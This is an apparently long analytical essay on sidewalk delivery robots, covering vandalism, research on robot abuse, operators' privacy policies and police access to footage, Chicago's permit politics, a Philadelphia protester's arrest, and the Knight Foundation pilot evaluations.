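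Video can also make the robots look worse than they are. A Los Angeles account called FilmTheRobotsLA collects clips of robots in people's way or stuck in the road, and its videos had tens of millions of views by September 2023. Neither kind of clip is useful for estimating how often such incidents happen.

### Theft, play and anger

Theft is the easiest motive to establish. The Hollywood men wanted the robot itself, while people who break into one are presumably after the food.

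Play probably explains much of the rest. People who kick a robot over and then stand it up again don't seem to want to destroy it. They may be curious about what it will do or showing off to a friend.

Anger is harder to document, because reporters and police rarely get to ask the attacker. Many people are angry about losing sidewalk space, but those who explain their anger tend to protest peacefully, like the retired professor whom Philadelphia police arrested in October 2026 for blocking a robot (Sottile, 2026, *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*). None of the attacks described here has a documented link to job losses, and the couriers interviewed in Seoul did not see the robots as competitors. Fear of surveillance may be another motive. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), a study of robotic trash barrels, describes people who hugged the robots,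 but also a man who looked around for whoever was in charge of them and became violent. The researchers inferred from his language that he associated the barrels with surveillance.

*Robot Vandalism* (2026) makes the strongest case for reading the attacks as political. It examines the burning of Waymo cars in Los Angeles, damage to a security robot in San Francisco and the destruction of hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, in Philadelphia in 2015. It argues that some of this destruction expressed wider social and political struggles and should not be dismissed as senseless. This is plausible for a car burned during a protest, but less convincing for a delivery robot whose attackers toppled it and then put it upright again. None of the paper's three cases involves a delivery robot.

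### Research on robot abuse

Much of the research comes from Japan. Dražen Brščić, Takayuki Kanda and colleagues put a human-like robot in a shopping mall and found that, when no adult intervened, children blocked its path, insulted it, and sometimes kicked and punched it. The researchers then programmed the robot to estimate the risk of abuse from the length of the interaction and the number and height of people nearby. When the risk was high, it moved towards taller people or a busier area, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*.

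This reduced the abuse, but the robot had to stop working to escape. A delivery robot would have the same problem, and it would also be heading for the most crowded part of the sidewalk.

Kanda and other colleagues later interviewed 23 children who had seriously abused the robot, including by touching it. Most had been curious about its reactions or had enjoyed the abuse. Many thought of the robot as human-like but abused it anyway. The sample is small, and children in a mall may not resemble adults on a street at night.

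There is less evidence on adults. In an experiment reported in *Too good to be true* (2024), either a person or a small humanoid robot offered passers-by free cookies. Twenty-one people stole cookies from the robot and none stole from the person. Eight people repeatedly pressed the robot's power button, although it told people not to touch it. People were willing to do small things to the robot that they would not do to a human, but nobody stole money.

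Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, tested whether a robot could stop children from blocking it by expressing anger. They asked ten members of their laboratory how they would react in the robot's place, and used the answers to design three expressions of anger. The "furious" robot swung its arm and spoke loudly and fast, the "quiet" one looked down and spoke at a lower pitch but louder than normal, and the "scolding" one lectured. By the paper's formula, a child had to block the robot continuously for about 33 seconds before it showed mild anger, and about 48 seconds before it showed strong anger.

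In the laboratory experiment, children obstructed the robot less often only when it displayed furious anger. Earlier attempts to win pity or use polite or emotional words had not worked well.

Copying this on a sidewalk would be risky. A robot that shouts "Get out of the way, now!" after half a minute would also shout at a wheelchair user who had no room to move. The robot would first have to tell people who won't move from people who can't, and the second group includes many of the people it most needs to treat well.

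### Friendly faces and loud alarms

Companies mostly rely on making their robots likeable. Serve gives its robots names and large eyes, and some of its newer robots talk to passers-by as cartoon characters. Eyes can be useful if they show which way a robot is about to turn. The eyes also help the business, which depends partly on people liking the robots.

If charm fails, some robots sound an alarm. Starship's robots screech when somebody picks them up, and Coco's manager told Semafor that its alarm "tends to deter tampering". A remote operator can also see what is happening and send a field worker. Kashani said Serve's cleaners remove graffiti at night unless it looks cool.

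Critics object that a friendly face wins sympathy for a company's property. A resident who pushes aside a metal box blocking a ramp is moving an obstacle, but the same push looks like bullying on video if the box has big eyes and a name. The company then gets some of the protection people normally give a child or an animal, even though its robot was blocking the ramp. Marieke Wieringa, a researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, has warned more generally that companies could use robots' apparent distress to manipulate people.

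The objection is strongest when the design affects an argument about public space. *More than just a Tool* (2024) treats delivery robots as potential "fellow road users", a phrase that would make a request to remove them sound unneighborly. But a face does not stop anyone from complaining to the city, and people still complain about robots that have one. If a drunk adult sees a robot's eyes and decides not to tip the heavy machine into a bicycle lane, other people benefit too.

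It is unclear whether the faces deter abuse. IEEE Spectrum suggested that adults are reluctant to abuse robots that respond in a lifelike way, but many of the children who attacked the robot in the mall considered it human-like. Serve could test this cheaply by covering the eyes on some of its robots for a month and comparing their repair bills with those of the rest.

### What the cameras record

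The operators' privacy policies differ most on sound and on how long the companies keep recordings. The four compared here are Serve Robotics' *Privacy Notice* (2026), the newest, updated in October; Avride's *Privacy Policy* (2025), revised in March 2026; and the policies of Starship Technologies (2025) and Coco (2022).

| Company | What the robots record | How long the company keeps it | When police may get it |
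|---|---|---|---|
| Serve Robotics | video and audio | no fixed period | after valid legal process, though another clause is broader |
| Starship Technologies | video, no audio | up to 30 days on the robot; 90 days for most uploads | "limited data", to prevent or detect a crime |
| Avride | video, with faces blurred by default before storage | as long as its purposes require | to meet legal duties or answer police orders and requests |
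| Coco | video | no period given | when the law requires it, to protect people or property, or to investigate crimes against Coco |

On paper, Starship collects the least data. Its robots have twelve cameras, but some film only from the knee down. Remote assistants see a blurred, low-resolution feed that stops once the robot is moving again. Starship keeps a small share of uploads for longer than 90 days, mainly for maps and analysis.

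Avride executives told a Dallas city committee in December 2024 that the robots would record faces and license plates and that the company would censor the images, according to KERA News' *Dallas' new delivery robots record faces, license plates* (2024). The blurring applies to video that Avride intends to store, and its remote operators may still watch a live view.

Serve's notice is the broadest. It covers "pedestrian movement patterns", and it allows Serve to use robot data to train AI and to share marketing and analytics data with authorized third parties. The shared data might include counts of people who walk past an advertisement on a robot, but Serve doesn't specify. In *Safety & Privacy*, also on its website, Serve promises to collect "only what we need to navigate safely". Marketing data doesn't fit that promise, though AI training data arguably does.

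It is also hard for a bystander to do anything about a recording. Serve's notice offers Californians the right to see and delete their data, but excludes information collected in public spaces. But it also lists the robots' video and audio among the data it collects from Californians and mentions extra identity checks for requests about robot data, so a bystander who wants a recording deleted should probably ask anyway, and give the time and place.

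The terms are clearer for people in Australia, where Serve has been preparing to launch. An addendum from September 2026 rules out facial recognition and promises that microphones will record only when particular events trigger them. Each robot there is to carry a QR code that links to the notice, though anyone close enough to scan the code will already have been recorded.

People in other countries may also handle the recordings. According to the addendum, Serve expects to disclose personal information to contractors or group companies in Mexico, the Philippines and Colombia, whose work includes teleoperation. Some of the people who help drive Serve's robots may therefore work in countries where the company reported no employees at the end of 2025.

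### The Los Angeles footage

The attempted theft in Hollywood in February 2023 led to the best-documented case of police using a delivery robot's footage. The robot left the scene by itself, and police arrested the two men. Serve had approached the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) in 2022 "to open a dialogue", and officers had visited its office.

In March the employee who had been driving the robot remotely emailed the video to an officer. In July the company uploaded footage again in response to a subpoena, along with a letter confirming the robot's cost. Aduke Thelwell, Serve's head of communications, said police had asked for the video before the company deleted it.

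A detective on the case told 404 Media that without the video there was "no way of identifying the perpetrators". But Thelwell said police had arrested the men after arriving at the scene, so the video may have been more useful for proving what they did than for identifying them.

Kashani published a set of principles that September, the same week as 404 Media's article. They included not using the robots for surveillance and not calling the police over every minor act of vandalism, according to Engadget's *A food delivery robot's footage led to a criminal conviction in LA*. His post said that Serve had reported the theft but did not mention that it had handed over footage. The LAPD responded that companies provided video only when they were victims of a crime, according to Westside Today's *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted “Bot-Napping”* (2023).

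Jason Koebler, who wrote the 404 Media article, sent similar records requests to other public offices. In San Francisco, the city attorney's office and the mayor's office found no records. The city attorney's office suggested trying the police and Public Works, which were more likely to have dealt with robots. Public records laws generally cover only records a government holds, so these requests can turn up an email to a detective but not the recordings that stay on a company's servers.

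Serve's policy is stricter today. In the section on robots, Serve promises to give police recordings only in response to valid legal process, such as a subpoena. Read literally, that would have ruled out the March 2023 email, sent four months before the July upload. But a later section lets Serve share information to protect its "rights, property, or safety", which seems to allow the same kind of email. Both clauses were already in Serve's 2025 notice.

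### Evidence and routine filming

A company that has been robbed should be able to show police a video of the robbery, as a shopkeeper would. Most people would accept that, and it involves few bystanders. It is harder to decide whether police should get footage of a crime that has nothing to do with the robot. Chris Gilliard, who studies surveillance, asked what would happen if police requested footage of a particular area, and doubted that companies had a policy for it. Serve now says it will comply with any lawful demand, and Starship's clause on preventing or detecting crime is not limited to crimes against Starship.

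If the cameras on Serve's robots ran for all of the 6,676 hours a day that the robots were available in late 2025, they recorded about nine months of footage every day. Yet the Hollywood case is the only conviction known to have relied on a delivery robot's footage. There may well be others, since companies don't appear to publish how many requests they get from police. San Francisco requires companies to have a privacy policy but also to give the city the photographs their robots take, so its rules protect bystanders from the company better than from the government.

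Deleting all footage quickly would hurt some bystanders, however. Video confirmed Trudy Perez's account of how a Starship robot knocked her down in Arizona, and she sued almost three years later, long after Starship's normal deletion dates. Companies could delete ordinary footage within 30 days, keep any recording of a collision or complaint until the dispute is over, and let the injured person have a copy. Cities could write these rules into permits, along with a warrant requirement for police who want footage of a crime that did not involve the robot.

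The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends that people who share a space with a robot be able to make informed decisions about their privacy. On a sidewalk, someone who doesn't want to be filmed can only cross the street, where they may meet another robot.

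## Was the public asked?

Companies and officials can point to four kinds of evidence that people who cannot avoid the robots may still have agreed to them. Elected representatives may have voted to allow the robots. Officials may have held a hearing or run a survey, which collects opinions but is usually not binding. Customers accept a delivery app's terms when they order, and most bystanders never object.

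A vote, a customer's agreement and bystanders' silence can't substitute for one another. A vote binds everyone in the area, but only on the plan that the representatives considered. A customer can agree to accept a delivery by robot, but not on behalf of the people the robot passes on the way. Bystanders who keep quiet may be content, or they may not know whom to tell.

### What Chicago's council approved

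Chicago has examples of all four, starting with a vote. In July 2022 Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed a pilot under the Emerging Business Permit, a two-year license for businesses that fit none of the city's usual categories. The council first had to define the robots in the municipal code and allow them on sidewalks. The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022) described the permit as "non-renewable" and the pilot as small.

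The council approved the change on 21 September. Companies would need a permit to run robots and would have to stay within zones set by the permit rules (City of Chicago, *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*, 2022). Officials would write those rules. The transportation department would assess whether the robots could work without inconveniencing pedestrians (Wetli, *The Robots Are Coming*, 2022). The council therefore decided that Chicago should try the robots, but left officials to choose which neighborhoods would get them.

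Most residents had little reason to pay attention. Starship had been delivering on the University of Illinois Chicago campus for about a year, and the university had asked the city to extend the pilot into the surrounding streets. WBBM Newsradio's *Robot food delivery pilot program gets green light* told listeners to expect more robots "in and around the campus", though Grocery Dive mentioned that other companies could apply. The committee agenda that included the robots also covered wheel clamps, pedicabs and taxi fuel surcharges, according to tldrgov's *Committee on License and Consumer Protection* (2022). Councils normally work this way, and nobody seems to have hidden anything. But a parent in Lincoln Park, a few miles to the north, could easily have missed the only vote on whether to allow robots at all.

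According to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), Coco did not start delivering until December 2024, in the West Loop and Fulton Market. By May 2025, its permit had only weeks left. Alderman Walter Burnett, whose ward was among the first two to get the robots, proposed renewing the supposedly non-renewable permit for two more years and letting the robots carry other companies' advertising. A city spokesperson told McDevitt (2025), in *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit*, that the company and the city needed more time to "test the viability" of Coco's business. The council evidently agreed, since the pilot now runs until May 2027.

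A company that had been delivering for six months had a fair case for more time. But while officials in 2022 mainly wanted to know whether the robots got in people's way, by 2025 they also wanted to know whether the business would work.

Coco was the only operator when Burnett made his proposal, and the spokesperson noted that others could still join. Serve joined that September, with 50 robots in 14 neighborhoods. The council therefore made both of its decisions before most of the robots arrived.

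The pilot cannot continue past May 2027 without the council's approval, and no vote appears to be scheduled yet. This requirement is a safeguard, but a weaker one than it looks, given what happened to the non-renewable permit. Chicagoans elect their mayor and council early in 2027, so they have an unusually good chance to ask the candidates about the robots.

In early December 2026, Serve was still expanding, bringing its robots to Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield, three South Side neighborhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). Neither company had worked on the South Side in February. It is unclear whether anyone asked the residents first. Some of them may have wanted the service for months, and nobody seems to have asked them about being left out either. Expanding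 five months before the deadline also means that more restaurants and customers will lose the service if the council lets the pilot lapse. For much the same reason, Norman Yee had wanted to act in San Francisco before residents became attached to a service.

### One ward's survey

Daniel La Spata, alderman for the 1st Ward, northwest of downtown, asked his constituents before letting the companies expand in the ward. Coco already covered the part east of Wood Street, and both companies wanted to cover the whole ward. On 2 February 2026 La Spata held an online meeting where residents could question both companies, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026). His office also ran a survey.

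Eight days later, in *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (2026), La Spata reported that 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with further expansion. He refused the expansion but let Coco keep its existing area. Briefly's headline, *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*, is misleading because he removed no robots.

About 500 people answered the survey, in a ward of about 55,000 residents, and roughly 420 respondents strongly opposed expansion. People who dislike something are usually keener to answer a survey about it, so the share of strong opponents across the whole ward was probably lower than 83.7%. If half the ward strongly opposed expansion, opponents would have had to be about five times as likely to answer as everyone else to produce that result, and if only a fifth did, about 20 times as likely.

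Either is possible when fewer than one resident in 100 replies, especially with a campaign against the robots already under way. So the survey is good evidence that several hundred people felt strongly, but it can't show what most of the ward thought. If the robots also had many keen supporters in the ward, very few of them replied.

Alex Nelson, who manages Serve's Chicago fleet, told WBEZ Chicago that he wanted to ask people who reject robots whether they would be happy for the same burrito to arrive in a car or truck. It is a good question, because someone might dislike robots but dislike double-parked cars even more. La Spata partly answered it in his newsletter, where he accepted that deliveries add to congestion but wanted the city to find other small vehicles that would not bring new problems.

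A better survey would be fairly cheap. If the city wrote to randomly chosen households and 400 people replied, the result would be accurate to within about five percentage points, as long as those people were not too different from the ones who didn't reply. The questions could include Nelson's.

La Spata's refusal carried weight partly because aldermen have leverage over where the robots go, although the city's 2022 description of the ordinance gave them no individual role in setting the zones. Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026) pointed out that the leverage comes from the companies' permits, which depend on city departments and the council. Two other aldermen, Bennett Lawson and Angela Clay, had sent out surveys the previous November, but it is unclear how their residents answered. How much say Chicagoans have over the robots therefore depends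 a good deal on who their alderman is.

### The petition for a pause

Josh Robertson, a Lincoln Park resident, started a petition in the summer of 2025 after his family first had to step out of a robot's way. On his campaign's page, No Sidewalk Bots' *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025), he asks the city to pause the pilot until it has released its findings on safety and disability access, held a public hearing on those findings and the effect on local jobs, and then set clear rules. Some coverage made the demand sound stronger, such as ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage* (2026), which described it as a petition to end the program.

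Robertson was aiming for 250 signatures and began by handing out flyers on foot, CBS News reported. He passed 1,000 on Thanksgiving Day, two days after the local CBS station featured the campaign on its evening news. By the middle of February he had more than 3,600, and by 20 March about 3,700, or about one Chicagoan in 700. Growth had slowed to perhaps 100 signatures a month. A petition mostly measures how many people have heard of it, so we can infer little from these figures about the views of Chicagoans who didn't sign.

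Robertson wants something close to what the city offered at the start. In 2022 Kenneth Meyer, who then ran the business licensing department, promised that the pilot would bring "accountability and transparency". His department and the transportation department review monthly reports from the companies, which must also report injuries. But neither department appears to have published any findings, and the licensing department declined to give WBEZ an interview. The departments could therefore satisfy the petition without changing anything on the sidewalk, by publishing what they already have and letting people question them about it.

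In March, after two robots had broken bus shelters, Mayor Brandon Johnson, Lightfoot's successor, said without waiting for the findings that there was "clearly a need for these forms of deliveries". Orders can show that customers want the service, but not whether it is worth the trouble to everyone else, which is Robertson's question.

Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told WBEZ that people with concerns can contact the company and that it replies to every email. That is good practice, but someone who writes in can't see how many others have complained or what Serve did about their complaints.

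### Customers and bystanders

Customers have the clearest choice of anyone. Where robots are available in Chicago, customers can choose how an order arrives, and they can opt out of robots altogether in the app. But opting out only changes how their own food is delivered, so they will still encounter robots carrying other people's orders.

The app's terms may commit users to resolving disputes with the company in private, but they can't settle much for passers-by who have never agreed to them. A large number of orders also doesn't show that the public has accepted the robots. Someone who orders lunch by robot every day has accepted the service, but may live on a wide street and never have to squeeze past one.

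Two lawsuits may show how far the law requires companies to get bystanders' consent. In October 2026, lawyers filed class actions in Chicago accusing Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* (2026). Illinois has an unusually strict law that generally requires a company to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face, which a robot could hardly do on a busy sidewalk. Ordinary photographs do not count as scans, so the cases may depend on what the robots' software does with the images. If the plaintiffs win, companies will no longer be able to treat a bystander's silence as consent to collect this kind of data.

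### An arrest in Philadelphia

Philadelphia's elected officials never had to approve the robots. The state legislature voted to allow them in 2020, and Uber Eats put Avride's robots on the city's sidewalks in March 2026. A Philadelphia City Council bill, *Amending Title 12 of The Philadelphia Code*, would regulate the robots "in certain circumstances". It is unclear when a member introduced the bill or what became of it, and state law would leave the city little power to regulate them.

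Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications at the University of Pennsylvania, spent months standing in front of delivery robots whenever she met one and had the time. She was protesting companies that replace human couriers to increase their profits, according to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026). Each protest usually delayed a delivery by a few minutes, Sottile reported.

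On 14 October Marvin saw a robot in Center City as she left a flu shot appointment, and stood in front of it for what she called "quite a long time". Officers asked her to step aside so it could finish its delivery. She repeatedly refused, and they arrested her.

Police charged a 78-year-old woman who had blocked a delivery robot with one count of disorderly conduct, according to *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026). They confirmed that they had been responding to a report of criminal mischief, a charge that normally involves property damage. When a reporter asked whether she planned to keep blocking robots, she answered, "I do. Why not?" She reportedly plans to fight the disorderly conduct charge in court, and there appears to be no ruling yet.

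Marvin argues that the First Amendment protects her right to protest on a sidewalk. American courts strongly protect speech on sidewalks, but they also let police keep sidewalks passable, and protesters have no general right to block other people. Marvin, however, seems to have blocked only a robot. Pennsylvania's traffic law counts the robot as a pedestrian, which might help the prosecution. But the same law requires robots to yield to people on foot, so a robot that waits for her is more or less following the law.

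The charge is also an awkward fit. Pennsylvania's disorderly conduct law covers fighting, unreasonable noise, obscene language, and hazardous or offensive conditions created for no legitimate purpose. Standing still doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, and protest is usually a legitimate purpose. A prosecutor could reply that Marvin had made her point long before the police arrived, and that by then she was only delaying a stranger's lunch.

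A good argument against giving people in Marvin's position a veto is that legislators voted for the robots, and one resident should not be able to overrule them on every block she walks down. If she wins, any determined person could hold a robot for an hour, and the industry could not operate if many people did. If she loses, police will in effect be clearing sidewalks for private deliveries. Either way, her arrest makes it harder to tell whether people who stay silent accept the robots, since most bystanders who dislike them will not risk arrest to show it.

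### Does opposition fade with familiarity?

Britain has a national poll, which is better evidence of general opinion than a ward survey or a petition. In October 2026 the charity Living Streets cited YouGov figures in which 60% of people in the UK said the robots should be kept off pavements. About 80% thought the machines might create difficulties for pedestrians who are blind or have limited mobility. YouGov normally weights its samples to match the population, so keen opponents are much less likely to be overrepresented. But Business Matters noted that Living Streets gave neither the sample size nor the dates. The exact wording of the questions is also unclear, and people asked whether robots "should" be on pavements might answer differently if the alternative were delivery by moped.

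Living Streets used the poll to call for a ban, though its spokesperson was slightly softer, asking the government to halt the deliveries until there had been a proper debate and a decision. Parliament has not yet voted on the robots, so the spokesperson was asking for the kind of consent that Chicago's council gave in 2022.

Miki Kuusi, chief executive of Deliveroo, which was about to start using Coco's robots in London, said it was easy to come up with fears "on paper in theory", but that people who see the robots on the street find that the machines blend in. This is a partly valid criticism of the poll, because Living Streets counted only seven British towns and cities with robots, so most of the people YouGov questioned had probably never had to walk around one.

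The evidence on Kuusi's claim is thin and mixed. Santa Monica has had robots since 2020, and the manager of its program says that complaints are rare, which is roughly what Kuusi would predict. In Chicago, two of the best-known critics grew less favorable over time. Ainsley Harris, a Lincoln Park mother of two, first found Coco's robots "kind of cute", then soured on them as more arrived on her narrow sidewalks. Robertson's family also enjoyed the first robot they saw, which was across the street. Reporters sought out people who had become critics, so these stories can't show how common the change is. They do suggest that the number of robots matters, and that getting used to ten robots a day may be harder than getting used to one.

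People may also stop complaining without coming to approve, because they have learned that complaining achieves nothing. Some objections don't depend on attitude, since a wheelchair user can't pass a robot on a 48-inch sidewalk no matter how familiar the robots become.

Kuusi's claim would be easy to test. Milton Keynes has had Starship's robots since 2018, so a pollster could put YouGov's questions to people there and in a similar town without robots. Deliveroo plans to expand to Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham, where Living Streets listed no robots in October, so researchers could question the same residents before the launch and a year after. La Spata's office may already have some of the evidence. If it asked respondents where they live, it could compare those east of Wood Street, who had been living with Coco's robots, with everyone else in the ward.

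### Who gets the sidewalk?

Even if a poll favored the robots, questions about public space would remain. Kristen Thomasen, a Canadian legal scholar, has argued that rules for robots in public also change the public space, and may benefit some of its users over others. A permit that limits a robot's speed and weight for safety also lets a company use a space that everybody shares. Thomasen concludes that a robot's entry should never take priority over people's common access to that space.

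On this view, officials should ask who benefits from the robots and who doesn't, as well as whether they are safe. A robot that never hits anyone still takes up about two feet of the sidewalk. Its customers, the restaurant and the company gain from that, while the people who have to move aside gain nothing. In Chicago's 2025 renewal, for example, the council allowed advertising, which let Coco earn money from passersby, who had no part in the deal.

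Cities already give sidewalk space to café tables, bike racks and bus shelters, which some people may never use. A moving robot occupies a spot for only seconds, while a café table stays all day, and robots might even free some space if they replace cars that would have stopped in a bike lane. These points seem right, but they weaken Thomasen's argument only somewhat. Cities usually decide where café tables may go, and often charge for them, because they recognize that the space is worth something. Thomasen's argument is a reason to regulate robots at least as carefully, and it would apply even if most people liked the robots.

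Some defenders of the robots would say this standard is too demanding. Nobody voted on strollers or delivery vans, and a city that needed everyone's agreement to each new use of its streets would never allow any. They would argue that people show what they accept by how they behave. Most people ignore the robots, many order from them, and Serve has reported interference on fewer than 1% of trips. If people found the robots intolerable, there should be many more signs of it.

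This is a reasonable reply to anyone who wants every bystander to consent. But silence is weak evidence that people accept the robots when it is hard to complain. Chicago added its 311 category for the robots in December 2025, a year after Coco's launch, so silence during that first year shows very little. In Philadelphia, Li Gordon-Washington had to search for someone to take her complaint after a robot bumped into her. Silence would be stronger evidence in a city where each robot displayed a number to call and officials published the complaints by neighborhood.

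Chicago could do most of this before May. It already has the 311 reports and the companies' monthly reports. If the departments published both, along with the number of trips in each ward, council members could see whether the complaints come from a few people or many, and whether they increase as the number of robots grows. After their first winter with the robots, Chatham residents could also see what the silence from three neighborhoods meant.

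## Do these deployments count as a test, and of what?

Chicago, like many cities, calls its program a pilot, which implies that someone is trying to learn something. Some supporters also argue that cities can learn from small delivery robots how to manage other machines. The Knight Foundation, a US charity, paid for robot pilots in four places in 2021. Lilian Coral, its director of national strategy and technology innovation, called them "a roadmap for how to deploy autonomous technology in cities across the country", according to *Pilot results* (Carey, 2022).

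### What a test needs

A test needs both a question that could have an unwelcome answer and a record of sidewalk conditions before the robots arrived. A city that wants to know whether robots make its sidewalks harder to use could spend a few weeks before deployment counting how often people step into the road or wait at a curb ramp. Without that baseline, it can't separate the effect of the robots from that of scooters and trash bins.

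Serious injuries are too rare to show up in a few thousand trips, so a trial of that size has to measure more common events, such as near misses. At Northern Arizona University, Gehrke and colleagues recorded how often people swerved or stopped for a robot, and measured the "post-encroachment time", the gap between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a robot forced somebody to swerve on one trip in 100, a trial of 1,400 trips would record about 14 cases, enough to place the true rate between one in 60 and one in 180.

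Someone who doesn't profit from a good result should review the data. The city should also decide in advance what would make it stop the deployment, such as a certain number of blocked curb ramps in a week. Otherwise it will decide when stopping would disappoint the company's customers, or in a hurry after a viral complaint, as the University of Pittsburgh did in 2019.

Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, argues that introducing a new technology is an experiment on society even if nobody is collecting data, because some of the effects appear only in use. In 2016 van de Poel proposed conditions for running such experiments responsibly. The people exposed should know about the experiment and be able to influence it and withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve it, and those running it should scale it up gradually. On this view, every robot fleet on a public sidewalk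 is an experiment, and bystanders can't withdraw except by avoiding the street.

Trials can also have purposes other than learning. Aidan While, Simon Marvin and Mateja Kovacic compared robot trials in San Francisco, Tokyo and Dubai, where governments had quite different reasons for hosting them. A government that mainly wants to attract companies may be satisfied with a trial even if it learns very little from it.

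### Four pilots that published results

The best-documented pilots are the four that the Knight Foundation funded, in Pittsburgh, San Jose, Detroit and Miami-Dade County. The foundation's $5.25 million grant was meant for testing robotaxis, but the partners switched to delivery robots because of the pandemic and changes in the driverless car market. Kiwibot supplied the robots, with up to ten and one human supervisor planned for each place, according to Robotics and Automation News (2021). The partners wanted to find out whether the robots could serve local goals without taking more space from people who walk or use wheelchairs, according to Streetsblog USA's *Pedestrian delivery robots have a lot of the same challenges as pedestrians* (2022).

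Pittsburgh came closest to a proper test. The city expected large companies to bring in robots within two years and wanted to prepare, according to the *Bloomfield Residents PDD One Pager* (2021), a handout for one of the neighborhoods involved. Some residents were already raising concerns, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2021) reported. Erin Clark, a policy analyst for the city, told the newspaper that the city wanted to know whether the robots could improve residents' lives, and that the answer might be no.

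The pilot ran from late June to December 2021, with deliveries starting from a library, a small pharmacy and a food truck. A team from Carnegie Mellon University observed the pilot on the sidewalks in exchange for helping the city with its data. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that no more than three robots were ever active at once and that residents placed nine orders in six months. Kiwibot also ran about 1,400 simulated deliveries, sending empty robots along the routes to create more encounters with pedestrians.

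It is unclear why there were only nine orders. Residents may not have wanted the service or may have found it too much trouble to use. Chase Klingensmith, who worked on the pilot for the city, told Carey that some partners relied on paper records or on systems that did not work well with Kiwibot's. In one case, people had to copy a web address by hand from a picture.

The simulated trips were a better test of how people on foot react, because they didn't depend on demand. But the conditions were easy. Many routes used wide or quiet sidewalks, the robots never went out in heavy rain or snow, and much of one neighborhood, Garfield, had sidewalks too broken or obstructed for them. The evaluators counted 3,000 trips without a reported safety incident. If that total includes Pittsburgh's simulated trips, they make up nearly half of it, so the record is largely evidence about good sidewalks in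 decent weather.

Pedestrians also had no way to tell a simulated delivery from a real one. They were literally subjects of an experiment, since the empty robots were there only to encounter them. The city held ten outreach events during the pilot, more than most cities do, but many people who encountered a robot had presumably not attended an event.

San Jose's pilot offered deliveries from a café, an urban farm, a pop-up community hub and a mall. Sarah Abroff, who led the project for the city, told Carey that most residents in interviews and casual surveys were open to the robots, though some feared job losses and surveillance. The result was clearly negative. The city could not find "an obvious use case" that benefited the community or local businesses, and at the time it had no plans for further trials. Other companies' robots arrived anyway, and officials were still drafting rules for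 them in July 2026. The 2021 finding concerned one company with a handful of partners, so it was a weak reason to keep out later firms with better robots and access to the big delivery apps. But the city could at least have used the pilot to draft rules.

Newlab, a technology incubator, ran the Detroit pilot because the city lacked the staff, and a delayed city permit cut it to three months. The robots struggled to cross wide streets before the light turned red, and the evaluators noted that pedestrians might have the same problem. Timing a few dozen pedestrians at the same crossings as a baseline would have shown whether the signals were too short for them as well. The Kiwibot model used in Pittsburgh could travel at 4 miles an hour, and American engineers normally time crossings for people walking at about 2.4, so a robot at full speed should have made it across. Perhaps the robots set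 off late or drove slowly.

Miami-Dade's pilot was mostly outreach. A nonprofit trained 13 local people as community liaisons, who visited neighborhoods over three days of demonstrations to talk to Kiwibot's staff and place orders.

The table scores the three longer pilots against the list.

| | Pittsburgh | San Jose | Detroit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | could the robots improve residents' lives? | is there a use that benefits residents or businesses? | general learning goals |
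| Baseline | none apparent | none apparent | none apparent |
| Measurements | trip and order counts, street observation, interviews | interviews, casual surveys | mostly interviews |
| Outside reader | Urbanism Next, Carnegie Mellon | Urbanism Next | Urbanism Next |
| Condition for stopping | end date only | end date only | end date only |

The evaluation of all four pilots was not fully independent. Howell, Steckler and Larco wrote *Piloting sidewalk Delivery Robots in Pittsburgh, Miami-Dade County, Detroit, and San Jose* (2022) for the University of Oregon's Urbanism Next Center, which had also coordinated the pilots with the foundation's money. They attended weekly meetings with the cities and Kiwibot and interviewed participants during and after the trials. Meetings and interviews are a good way to learn why a permit was late, but participants may not know how often a robot forced somebody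 off the sidewalk.

The Knight Foundation, which funded the program, also hoped for a particular result. Its *New report outlines roadmap for cities to deploy autonomous delivery technology* treats deployment as the goal, and Coral considered it a success that the program had "increased excitement and reduced skepticism". A trial that tries to win residents over can't also be a neutral measure of what they think. Still, the funding did not prevent unflattering results, such as San Jose's failure to find a use for the robots. Urbanism Next also concluded that there was "strong value in city-level control" while the technology and business models were still maturing.

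Pittsburgh could run a careful trial and send its feedback to PennDOT. Unlike San Jose, though, it could not write a rule based on what it learned, because Pennsylvania's legislature had already taken that power away.

Today's commercial fleets make far more trips than these pilots did but do worse on most of the list. Chicago's departments receive monthly reports but have published no findings. San Francisco has strict reporting requirements for tests, but hardly anyone has run one. A city could fix much of this at little cost. For example, deliveries have not yet started in some of the British towns where Deliveroo wants to operate, so their councils could still record a baseline.

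### What carries over to other machines

Permits carry over well between driverless cars and delivery robots, particularly when a regulator can restrict where a machine operates without shutting down the whole service. In November 2026 California's state regulator barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, Fortune reported. The cars kept running on city streets. A city could likewise close a few narrow crossings to delivery robots after complaints.

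The level of government is different, though. San Francisco decides whether Serve may use its sidewalks, but it could not have ordered Waymo off the freeway. A state agency is the natural choice to regulate freeways because they run through many cities, but that argument for state control is weaker for sidewalks.

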